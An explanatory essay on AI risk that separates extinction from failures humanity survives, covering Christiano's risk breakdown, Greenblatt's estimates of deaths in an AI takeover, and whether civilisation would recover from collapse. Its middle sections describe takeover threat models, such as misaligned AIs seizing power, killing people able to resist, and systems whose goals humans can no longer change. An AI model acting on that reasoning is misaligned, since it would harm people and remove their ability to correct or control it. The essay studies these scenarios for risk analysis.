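# Is the chance of a safe AI transition low, even if humanity survives?

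## What would count as failure if humanity survives?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a tool that people use to systems that can do most of the work and decision-making people now do. Public debate about its dangers tends to focus on whether AI will kill everyone. People often sum up their view in a single probability of disaster, informally called p(doom), and often don't say which disaster they mean. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% might mean the death of every human being, a war that kills hundreds of millions, a dictatorship that never ends, or machines in charge of a living and well-fed population. These outcomes have different causes, and someone could sensibly think one of them very unlikely and another about as likely as not.

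Most of the terms for distinguishing these outcomes come from philosophers who study humanity's long-run future, above all from Nick Bostrom and from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

### The outcomes and their names

Extinction is a demanding standard because it requires the death of all humans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live scattered across the planet and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. A deadly engineered disease, for example, would cause extinction if it reached everyone, including people on remote islands, polar stations and submarines, and nobody was immune.

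A global catastrophe is an event, or a series of events, that kills at least 10% of the world's people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Black Death may be the one historical case that comes near, though European civilisation did not collapse. Ord noted on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that it killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and perhaps one in ten people worldwide.

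An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That potential is the range of futures still open to people, especially the good ones. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that destroys civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild, and their descendants live as foragers for as long as the species lasts.

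In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims govern the world, whether or not people die. Ord offered Fitch a comparison with chimpanzees, which are clever but live at the mercy of humans. Some chimpanzees are safe and well fed, but they have no control over whether they stay that way.

Permanent disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans no longer have a real say over their future. For example, an elected parliament might still meet and vote while automated systems run the tax office, the courts and the power grid, but its votes could no longer change what those systems aim at. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the term only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Ordinary delegation does not qualify, because people can take back the decisions they hand over. The process is called gradual disempowerment when the loss happens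 step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government without any sudden seizure of power.

Takeover and permanent disempowerment overlap but are not the same. If people overthrew their AI rulers after ten years, there would have been a takeover but no permanent disempowerment. If a human dictator used obedient AI to rule the world forever, no AI system would have taken over, and a handful of people would have a great deal of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify how influence must be spread among people for humanity to count as having it, so it is unclear whether this case fits their definition.

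A failure that humanity survives could be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change once the world has reached it. Greaves (2023) gives an example in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, life becomes miserable for almost everyone, and a resistance forms. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. For the rest of human history, people keep hoping for its overthrow, which is rational given what they can see. Lock-in need not be bad, since a just constitution that nobody could ever subvert would also count.

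### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines four classes of existential risk in relation to technological maturity, by which he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off permanently, perhaps in some comfort. Flawed realisation means that humanity gets the technology but uses it dismally and cannot correct the mistake. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and intricate machine civilisation in which nothing is conscious, so nobody can enjoy it. In subsequent ruination, a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects but later wrecks them, say in a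 war between settled planets thousands of years from now.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in. That outcome can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A few people can force one on everybody else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A dystopia that nobody wants can arise if each person or country does what competition demands and the combined result is awful for all of them. And most people might want one because they are mistaken about what makes their world worth having.

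The two schemes cover much the same outcomes but classify them differently. A world regime that banned science forever would be permanent stagnation for Bostrom and a dystopia for Ord. The schemes differ most clearly on the pleasant plateau. It fits easily under Bostrom's stagnation, but calling it a dystopia requires the further claim that a comfortable life for everyone has "little or no value" compared with what was possible. Neither scheme has a category for AI takeover, which is a cause that could lead to extinction, to a dystopia, or conceivably to neither.

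### Permanence and the number of deaths

Both schemes leave out many terrible events. Ord excludes "new dark ages", however dreadful, because people could come out of them. Later generations can repair the damage from a temporary disaster, but not from a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point with two cases. Enormous loss of life could leave survivors with a workable route back to civilisation, while a large and healthy population could remain powerless for good. The second case is the worse existential catastrophe, even though more people die in the first.

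Greaves turns the idea into something close to a formula. Take the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by how probable each is. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(future) − E(future if C) > α × [E(future) − E(future if X)]

where X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction. In words, C must destroy nearly as much expected value as extinction would. Greaves suggests 90% for α and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

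In an invented example, the future is worth 100 on average and extinction is worth 0. A world dictatorship then takes over. It would be worth 5 if it lasted, but there is a 1% chance that someone overthrows it and restores the old prospects. The expected value is now about 6, so the loss is 94 and the event counts, even though escape is still possible. Greaves uses a case like this one to argue that "permanent" cannot mean that recovery is strictly impossible, since almost nothing is strictly impossible. If the chance of escape were 40%, the expected value would be 43, and the loss of 57 would count if α were 50% but not if it were 90%. Greaves thinks the boundary should be vague because the concept is vague.

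On the same scale, a war that kills a billion people and leaves a 98% chance of full recovery counts as a long-run loss of about 2 out of 100. This disturbing result follows from weighing the whole future of the species far more heavily than any single generation. It is a good reason to judge mass death separately, and not only by whether it is "existential".

This formula doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss would be as great as that from extinction, even though the torture would be over by 2200. She suggests that one might add permanence to the definition to exclude such cases, for the practical reason that the dangers people actually worry about would all make the future permanently worse.

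Nobody can observe permanence directly, either. Someone judging an AI-backed dictatorship a year after it took power could not be sure that it would last. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. A claim of permanent loss therefore needs an argument for why recovery is impossible, as well as evidence that something terrible has happened.

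### What studies mean by "catastrophe"

Researchers who ask experts for probabilities need events that someone could later check, and most define those events in terms of deaths or money. Their thresholds vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on a panel of experts and practised forecasters, uses two thresholds in one survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, uses a threshold between those two.

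| Study | Name for the event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Major AI-driven harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage |
| MIT | Catastrophic outcome | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Global catastrophe | Over a tenth of the world's population dead within five years |

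The highest death threshold is about 16 million times the lowest. The money thresholds also differ. An AI-driven cyberattack that killed nobody and did $110 billion of damage, less than Hurricane Katrina did, would be a "catastrophic outcome" in one study but only a "harm event" in the other. A headline about the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore means very little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

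None of the three thresholds requires permanent harm. The intangible harms on MIT's list come closest, but democratic norms have collapsed in many countries and later recovered.

### Three tests of success

Three separate questions help in judging how the AI transition turns out. Did the world avoid mass death (a global catastrophe)? Did it avoid permanent loss (an existential catastrophe)? Did humanity go on to achieve most of the good it could have? William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a strict version of the third standard, which they call a near-best future. Such a future has at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach.

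Suppose that in 2080 ten billion people are alive and healthy. There has been no war for decades and nobody is poor. AI systems run companies and government ministries, and they still pursue the targets that officials gave them in the 2040s: rising output, low unrest and few complaints. Several governments have tried to change the targets. Each attempt failed because no human any longer understands the systems well enough to replace them, and every institution that might have forced a change depends on them. The systems have also begun to turn the asteroids and the nearer planets into factories that build more factories.

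This outcome is a permanent loss, even though it clearly avoids mass death and would count as a triumph if only deaths mattered. People have no realistic way to regain control, and the resources that could have supported a far larger and better civilisation are going to something that benefits nobody. Most of humanity's potential is lost, so most of the achievable good is lost too.

A future can fall far short of what was achievable even if people remain able to change course. If the governments of 2080 had a working procedure for setting new targets, but everything else stayed the same, permanent loss would be a risk rather than a certainty. Yet if voters were content and generation after generation left the targets alone, the factories would keep spreading and most of the achievable good would still never come about.

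### The objection from contested values

Claiming that ten billion comfortable people have lost most of their potential requires a substantial moral theory, whereas counting deaths requires none. A critic can fairly object that, under the wider definitions of failure, an outcome counts as a disaster only because it falls short of a philosopher's preferences.

Greaves shows that people disagree even about whether early extinction would be bad. That conclusion follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, because extinction prevents an enormous number of lives. "Person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, support it much less clearly. People who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness may not accept it, and some people think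 the end of humanity would be a net gain because of what humans do to animals. These disagreements are a problem for any definition that judges how bad other outcomes are by comparing them with extinction.

She replies that people who reject the measure can still use the concept, and would probably apply it to some of the same events. Both a totalist and someone who cares only about suffering would consider a permanent totalitarian regime with miserable subjects a catastrophe. She also doesn't expect a purely factual definition to help much, because two people with different values would then agree on which events count but still disagree about how bad those events are.

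The reply is convincing for the foragers and the dictatorship but weaker for gentler outcomes. AI systems might, for example, take permanent control and give everyone an excellent life. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling such a loss of control existential depends partly on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The comfortable plateau is even harder to judge, because a totalist who thinks that trillions of happy lives were possible will see an almost complete loss, while someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may see a success.

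The objection therefore barely affects the test of mass death. Under the test of permanent loss, the worst cases still count as failures, but it becomes unclear whether the mild ones do. The objection is serious for the test of achievable good, because anyone who forecasts that the future will reach a tenth of its possible value is relying on a particular theory of value. A reader with a different theory could accept every factual step and arrive at a different number.

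## How can the chance of failure be much higher than the chance of extinction?

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what their developers intend, published guesses about how badly AI could turn out. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that time. The second figure is more than twice the first because it also includes futures that are irreversibly spoiled even though most people survive.

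### Christiano's estimates

Christiano's 46% is the sum of three parts. AI takeover accounts for 22 points, with 15 for takeover by systems that people build and 7 for takeover by the still smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. Takeovers in which most people die make up 11 of those 22 points. Another 9 points cover most people dying from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism in a period of rapid change. The last 15 points cover every other way of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, or collective madness.

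| Route | Most people die | Most people live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Other deadly causes | 9 | – | 9 |
| Other ways of spoiling the future | – | 15 | 15 |
| Total (percentage points) | 20 | 26 | 46 |

So 26 of the 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people live but the future is lost. This split assumes that if a takeover kills most people, it does so within ten years. Christiano applied that time limit to the deaths but not to the 22% chance of takeover, though he later told a reader that almost all his takeover risk fell within the ten years. If 3 of the 26 points were takeovers in which AI killed most people in year fifteen, the 26 would drop to 23.

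"Most" here means more than half, so the 26 points include outcomes with mass death. A takeover that killed three billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would still fall within those points. Christiano also counts every takeover as a failure, though he allows that life under AI rule might not be terrible. A reader who would accept being treated well by AI rulers could subtract some of those 11 points from the total.

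He told readers not to take the figures too seriously, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems was closely related to his job. The estimates also assume that people make realistic efforts to prevent disaster. He thought that 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover.

Christiano's more recent figures are for much shorter periods. In September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened. By mid-November he considered an AI takeover within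 a year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

In a Toronto lecture a few days earlier, he had put the chance of a wider event at about 20%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) describes that event as misaligned AI stopping people from living normally within a year, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. These figures suggest growing alarm about the near term, but they do not update the 46%, which covered a decade and included failures unrelated to takeover.

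### Would a takeover kill everyone?

AI systems with total power might leave many people alive despite having no use for them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, an average of about half the people then alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He thought the actual toll could be anywhere from almost nobody to everyone. He counted some fates short of death as deaths, such as an AI altering people's minds against their will so much that they became effectively different people.

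The largest danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial growth. AIs that wanted resources might build factories and power plants until the oceans boiled, or take the planet apart for materials. Everyone would die unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. But he argues that moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AIs would then lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight concern for humans could be enough for them to save people.

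He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have some such motive. He gave a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves a chance of about 70% (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that cared much more, or did not want to expand quickly, he estimated that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity in 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%.

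AIs might also kill people to win or keep power. In takeovers where industrial growth did not cause extinction, Greenblatt expected this to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He added a 4% chance of extinction by AIs that actively wanted people dead, perhaps because of a strange preference about humans picked up in training. Together with the risk from industrial growth, these bring the chance of extinction in a takeover to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expected about 35% of people to die, so across all takeovers roughly half of people would die on average.

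This depends mostly on whether the AIs would have any motive to spare people. Greenblatt suggests that training might leave an AI with some regard for humans, or that someone else might reward it for keeping humans alive. The rewarder could be an alien civilisation the AI meets later, or a partner in "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

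Others find this far too hopeful. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. A critic commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who much prefers peaches to apples just buys peaches instead of filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over the humans.

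Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, the kind that leads an agent to accept small sacrifices. Even people with fairly utilitarian views, he noted, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics answered that this generalises from a single example, humans, who evolved as social animals while AIs did not. Current AI models seem fairly nice. How much that tells us about their successors was a main point of disagreement between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted. But this niceness is weaker evidence here than it looks, because we need to know how nice AIs would be if they took over, and a takeover would itself be a sign that training had failed to give them decent aims.

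The argument from trade is even weaker. It requires that someone out there cares about human survival, that the AI takes such bargains seriously, and that nobody offers the AI more for something else. One commenter pointed out that a buyer might be content with a frozen copy of humanity or a pleasant zoo.

Greenblatt and his critics also disagreed about how violent a takeover would be. Greenblatt was somewhat reassured that human coups often kill few people, and argued that mass killing could provoke a response that an AI would do better to avoid. Critics replied that coup leaders need a population to rule and foreign buyers for its exports, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have a strong reason to remove people who could still fight back.

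Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the exchange. He raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. If that second figure also refers to industrial growth alone, as the context suggests, the same calculation gives a chance of extinction given takeover of about one in three. A summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) puts his chance of some form of takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. Multiplying that by his original 25% chance of extinction given takeover would imply a chance of extinction through takeover of about 9 or 10%. Using the revised one in three would raise it to about 12 or 13%.

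His reasons make survival after a takeover a serious possibility, but they can't support a number as definite as 25%. The gap between failure and extinction depends only partly on that number. If every takeover in Christiano's table killed everyone, deaths would account for 31 of the 46 percentage points, and the other 15 would still be failures that don't kill most people. If no takeover killed most people, deaths would account for only 9.

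### Adding up the routes

Christiano could add 22, 9 and 15 because he defined them so that no future falls under two headings. Most estimates do not combine so easily. Adding his 22% for takeover to his 20% for the death of most people gives 42%, but this counts the 11 points in which a takeover kills most people twice. The chance that at least one of the two happens is 31%. The general rule is

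P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Several unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a high total risk, depending on how the routes are related. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance. If no two can happen together, the total is 50%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all depend on one cause, such as a reckless race between AI developers, and either all happen or none does, it is 10%. A long list of dangers is therefore not enough to show that the overall risk is high.

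Chains of required steps cause the opposite problem, because treating the steps as independent can make the risk look too low. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery all fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all six would fail only 1.6% of the time. But haste that ruins alignment could also ruin testing and oversight. If the first step still had a 50% chance of failing, but each later step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had failed, all six would fail 16% of the time, ten times as often. This figure would still cover only one route to failure.

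The same mistake can make the future look too bleak. Suppose a good outcome requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance. Multiplying gives 26%. But governments competent enough to manage the first might well manage the rest. If each later success were 95% likely given the earlier ones, the chance would be 62%. It would be higher still if some of the six were not necessary, for example because alignment was easy enough that weak governance did no lasting harm. Sienicki and Sienicki add that multiplying risk factors makes the total zero whenever one factor is zero, which is wrong for AI autonomy because a person could do enormous damage with a system that has none.

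Their October 2026 paper separates two broad routes to permanent loss. In the catastrophe route, an AI-related failure spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a disaster, and survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what matters. The loss-of-agency route is gradual disempowerment that becomes permanent, which can happen without a disaster. They express the total as

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

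where Q is the chance of avoiding every kind of permanent loss after a catastrophe. They do not estimate any of these quantities. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 70% would contribute 6 points. If permanent loss without catastrophe had a 10% chance, the total would be 16%, and an analyst who studied only disasters would miss most of it.

The two terms don't overlap, but the same cause can increase both. Competition between companies, for example, might make a disaster more likely and also speed up the transfer of decisions to AI. Q can be misleading on its own. If better safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, mainly by preventing recoverable ones, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe might fall only from 6% to 5%. Q would then drop from 70% to 50%, which looks like a setback even though the world has become safer.

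Christiano's estimates fit this formula if "catastrophe" means the death of most people within ten years. The first term is then 20% and the second is 26%, but only if Q is zero, which means he assumed that humanity would never recover from losing most of its people. He admitted that he was somewhat imprecise here, because he treated the death of most people from causes other than takeover as nearly the same thing as extinction. If civilisation recovered in half of those cases, their 9 points would become 4.5 and his total would be 41.5%.

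### How reporting blurs the distinction

In the same spring that Christiano published his estimates, a Fortune (2023) article made them easy to misread. It quoted a podcast in which he gave "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die. The first figure is close to his 46% and the second is in line with his 11%. But the article introduced both with the prospect that AI could "annihilate" humanity, so a reader who remembered only "50-50" would greatly overestimate how likely he thought annihilation was.

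An estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also been reported alongside estimates of extinction. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without mentioning extinction. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an article about the odds of human extinction, gave that figure just after Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction. On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave Amodei's estimate as 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". That article warned that people use "doom" in different senses, but listed several people's estimates without sorting them by meaning.

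In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave a much clearer figure, a chance of over 10% that humans go extinct within a decade. He and Amodei could hold the same views, because someone who thought extinction 11% likely and other terrible outcomes 14% likely could truthfully give either number. If Amodei's 25% divided in the same proportions as Christiano's 46%, it would consist of about an 11% chance that most people die and a 14% chance of a failure that most people survive. But the words Axios quoted don't show how Amodei would divide it.

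## Would civilisation recover from a catastrophe that most people survived?

A disaster that killed 800 million people would leave more than seven billion alive. Its long-term harm would depend on what the survivors could rebuild. Christiano's 46% estimate includes the assumption that humanity would never recover from losing most of its people, but most researchers who study collapse expect survivors to regain industrial technology eventually. They are much less sure what kind of society would regain it.

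### How AI could contribute to mass death

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes the worry that language models could give groups the advice they need to develop biological weapons. If more states and terrorist groups had these weapons, someone might use them, or a disease might leak from a laboratory, as diseases have from even highly secure ones. Bales thought the models of February 2025 probably added little to this risk, but models have become far more capable since.

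AI could also lead to a war between major powers. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) imagines a country that is losing the race to superintelligence and attacks its rival out of fear. The war turns nuclear, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and fewer than a billion people survive. A smaller nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions but leave most people alive.

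Infrastructure could fail because attackers use AI to break into it or because the AI running it makes mistakes. Bales points out that an automated system might make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents, if one failure can bring down a whole network. Past attacks have been far smaller than this. WannaCry, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A blackout would have to stop food and water supplies in many countries for weeks to kill hundreds of millions, so infrastructure failure seems more likely to worsen a war or pandemic than to kill that many people on its own.

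### Polycrisis and accumulative risk

A polycrisis is a set of harms that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm, that together they could do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. For two harms A and B, the second claim is

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Suppose a pandemic would kill 100 million people if the electricity stayed on, and a long blackout would kill 20 million if there were no pandemic. If they struck together, hospitals would lose power just as they filled up, and many of the engineers who could repair the grid would be ill. The combined toll might be 400 million, rather than the 120 million we get by adding the separate tolls.

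Bales focuses mostly on harms that weaken society's ability to deal with any problem. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, much as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may not notice how bad things are, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

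In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses irreversibly after a shock it could once have absorbed. Studying only the final shock would miss most of the cause. Deaths spread over fifteen years might come too slowly to count as a global catastrophe.

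Bales deliberately considers only how things could go wrong. He sets aside the possibilities that AI will help defenders more than attackers and that an early accident will lead to careful regulation. This suits his aim of showing that the scenario deserves study, but it means we cannot infer from his argument how likely a polycrisis is.

The step from severe harm to permanent loss is also the most speculative. Bales focuses on extreme concentrations of power, a gradual loss of control to AI, and AI takeover, and mentions greater vulnerability to pandemics and nuclear war only in a footnote. But he argues persuasively that an AI system could seize power with much less ability than it would need today if society were divided and already depended on AI for most decisions.

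### Where a chain of failures could be interrupted

A small group that wants to engineer a pandemic but lacks the expertise might begin by asking an AI model for help. The developer could prevent the model from helping by testing its models for dangerous knowledge, training them to refuse, and restricting access to the most capable ones. These measures fail if the group can get a capable model without safeguards. The group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives suppliers and police a chance to notice.

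If the disease got out, health authorities might contain it while few people were infected. Failing that, air filtration, ultraviolet light and protective equipment could slow its spread while scientists developed a vaccine. Power-station staff, lorry drivers and water engineers might also fall ill or stay at home, so governments could house essential workers near their workplaces and prepare backup supplies of food, water and heat. If all of this failed and hundreds of millions died, the damage to civilisation would be permanent only if the survivors also failed to rebuild.

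Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. A test in which a model gives dangerous advice is little evidence about whether a pandemic would shut down the power grid, and even less about whether civilisation would recover. Blocking one essential step stops this chain but not others. A model's refusal to help wouldn't prevent a leak from a government laboratory, whereas clean indoor air and backup power help wherever the disease came from. The polycrisis argument is a reason not to rely on having many barriers, because widespread distrust could weaken disease reporting, vaccination and cooperation between governments at once.

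### The case that survivors would rebuild

The most detailed work on survival after a collapse is *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and effective government, for more than six months. She judges how likely each of three disasters would be to lead to extinction within about a generation.

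| Share killed at once | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If 8 million people survived in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and a problem that reached all of them would make extinction more likely.

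In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse, and most of the experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that all critical systems would fail everywhere. But if they did, she expects that only tens of millions of people would survive indefinitely, by farming, hunting and gathering after leftover supplies ran out. Humanity would still escape extinction, but billions of people who survived the initial catastrophe could die if food, water and power supplies were not maintained.

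Past disasters give some reason to expect recovery. According to a video by A Happier World, based on a chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Europe's population recovered from the Black Death within two centuries, and the plague did little lasting harm to the continent's technology or economy. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. However, survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no intact country to help them, as Hiroshima did. The city of Rome, whose empire collapsed, took about 1,400 years to surpass its ancient peak population.

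### How long it might take

Florian Jehn (2024) estimates that survivors who lost both industry and farming would need about 5,000 years to recover at the pace of past societies, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That allows 2,000 years to establish agriculture, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialise. The estimate assumes a good climate and that each step happens. Jehn expects survivors to reach pre-industrial levels if the planet is not too badly damaged, but is unsure whether they would industrialise, since the Industrial Revolution arguably began only once.

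In a companion draft published in 2022, Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if the first Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident. She expects survivors to progress 3 to 90 times faster than people did the first time, because they would have books, scrap metal and machines to copy. That range is the product of several factors. The largest, which she calls very speculative, is a speed-up of 5 to 10 times from the survival of institutions and values such as property rights and the scientific method. Without it, survivors would progress between about half as fast and 9 times as fast as people did the first time, and her estimate of 100 to 3,700 years would rise to roughly 1,100 to 18,000.

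She then asks whether a natural disaster would wipe people out before they finished rebuilding. If recovery takes T years on average and natural extinction would take E years on average, the chance of recovering first is roughly

P(recovery) = E / (E + T)

With E at 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. With E at 14,000 years, a much harsher limit based on our own species alone, the chance falls to between 32% and 93% if the first Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident. Neither estimate accounts for further man-made disasters or for an obstacle that never goes away. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she had come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds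 of thousands of years.

Depleted fuel is a less serious obstacle to recovery than it first appears. Jehn and A Happier World worry that people have already used much of the easily reached coal. Rodriguez replies that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and that charcoal could replace some coal. She is less confident that there would be enough fuel for several recoveries.

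Knowledge might be harder to keep. About 80,000 libraries are in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare, so many books would last for centuries. But practical skills are hard to learn from books, and small populations tend to lose skills over generations. People largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, even though Roman buildings were still standing.

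A world with seven billion survivors would start from a far better position than these estimates assume, because most farms, factories and engineers would still be there. Broken supply chains would be the more immediate danger. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, and others think that losing half the population or less could cause a collapse, because the global economy is efficient but fragile. One expert told Rodriguez about a hypothesis that the economy would fail if 40% of people were dead or not working, though she could find no written source for it. A frightening pandemic might keep that many people at home while killing far fewer.

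Little is known about how people would cope. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, point out that disaster psychology usually assumes stable institutions and a coordinated recovery, neither of which survivors could count on.

### What kind of society would recover?

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to be permanent or to lead to extinction, though he does not rule out either. Commenting on A Happier World's video, he said it was more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

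OscarD reports that MacAskill thinks today's level of democracy is unusually high and would probably be lower if history ran again, and that he expects a culture that had been through a catastrophe to be less cooperative and less trusting. The philosopher Nick Beckstead similarly worries that a disaster could hit open societies hardest and strengthen authoritarian ones.

OscarD thinks both are too confident, and mainly concludes that nobody knows. After a nuclear winter, the least damaged places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Communities that cooperate might also outlast those that loot, and memories of democracy could survive for centuries. The point about geography is a good answer to Beckstead for nuclear war, but it applies less clearly to a pandemic. It also doesn't show that democracies would stay democratic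 through years of hunger.

### If AI survives the disaster, or caused it

Most of this research treats the disaster as something that ends. If an AI system had attacked people and was still running, the surviving groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent. If there were a 10% chance that it would find and destroy every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. The AI might also let people live but stop them from rebuilding, which would be a permanent loss without extinction.

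An AI that had no part in the disaster, or had only advised the terrorists who caused it, might greatly help the survivors. It could teach medicine and engineering and answer questions that a book cannot. But it would need electricity and working chips, and survivors without global supply chains would struggle to replace the chips as they failed. Whoever controlled the remaining data centres could also gain enormous power over everyone else.

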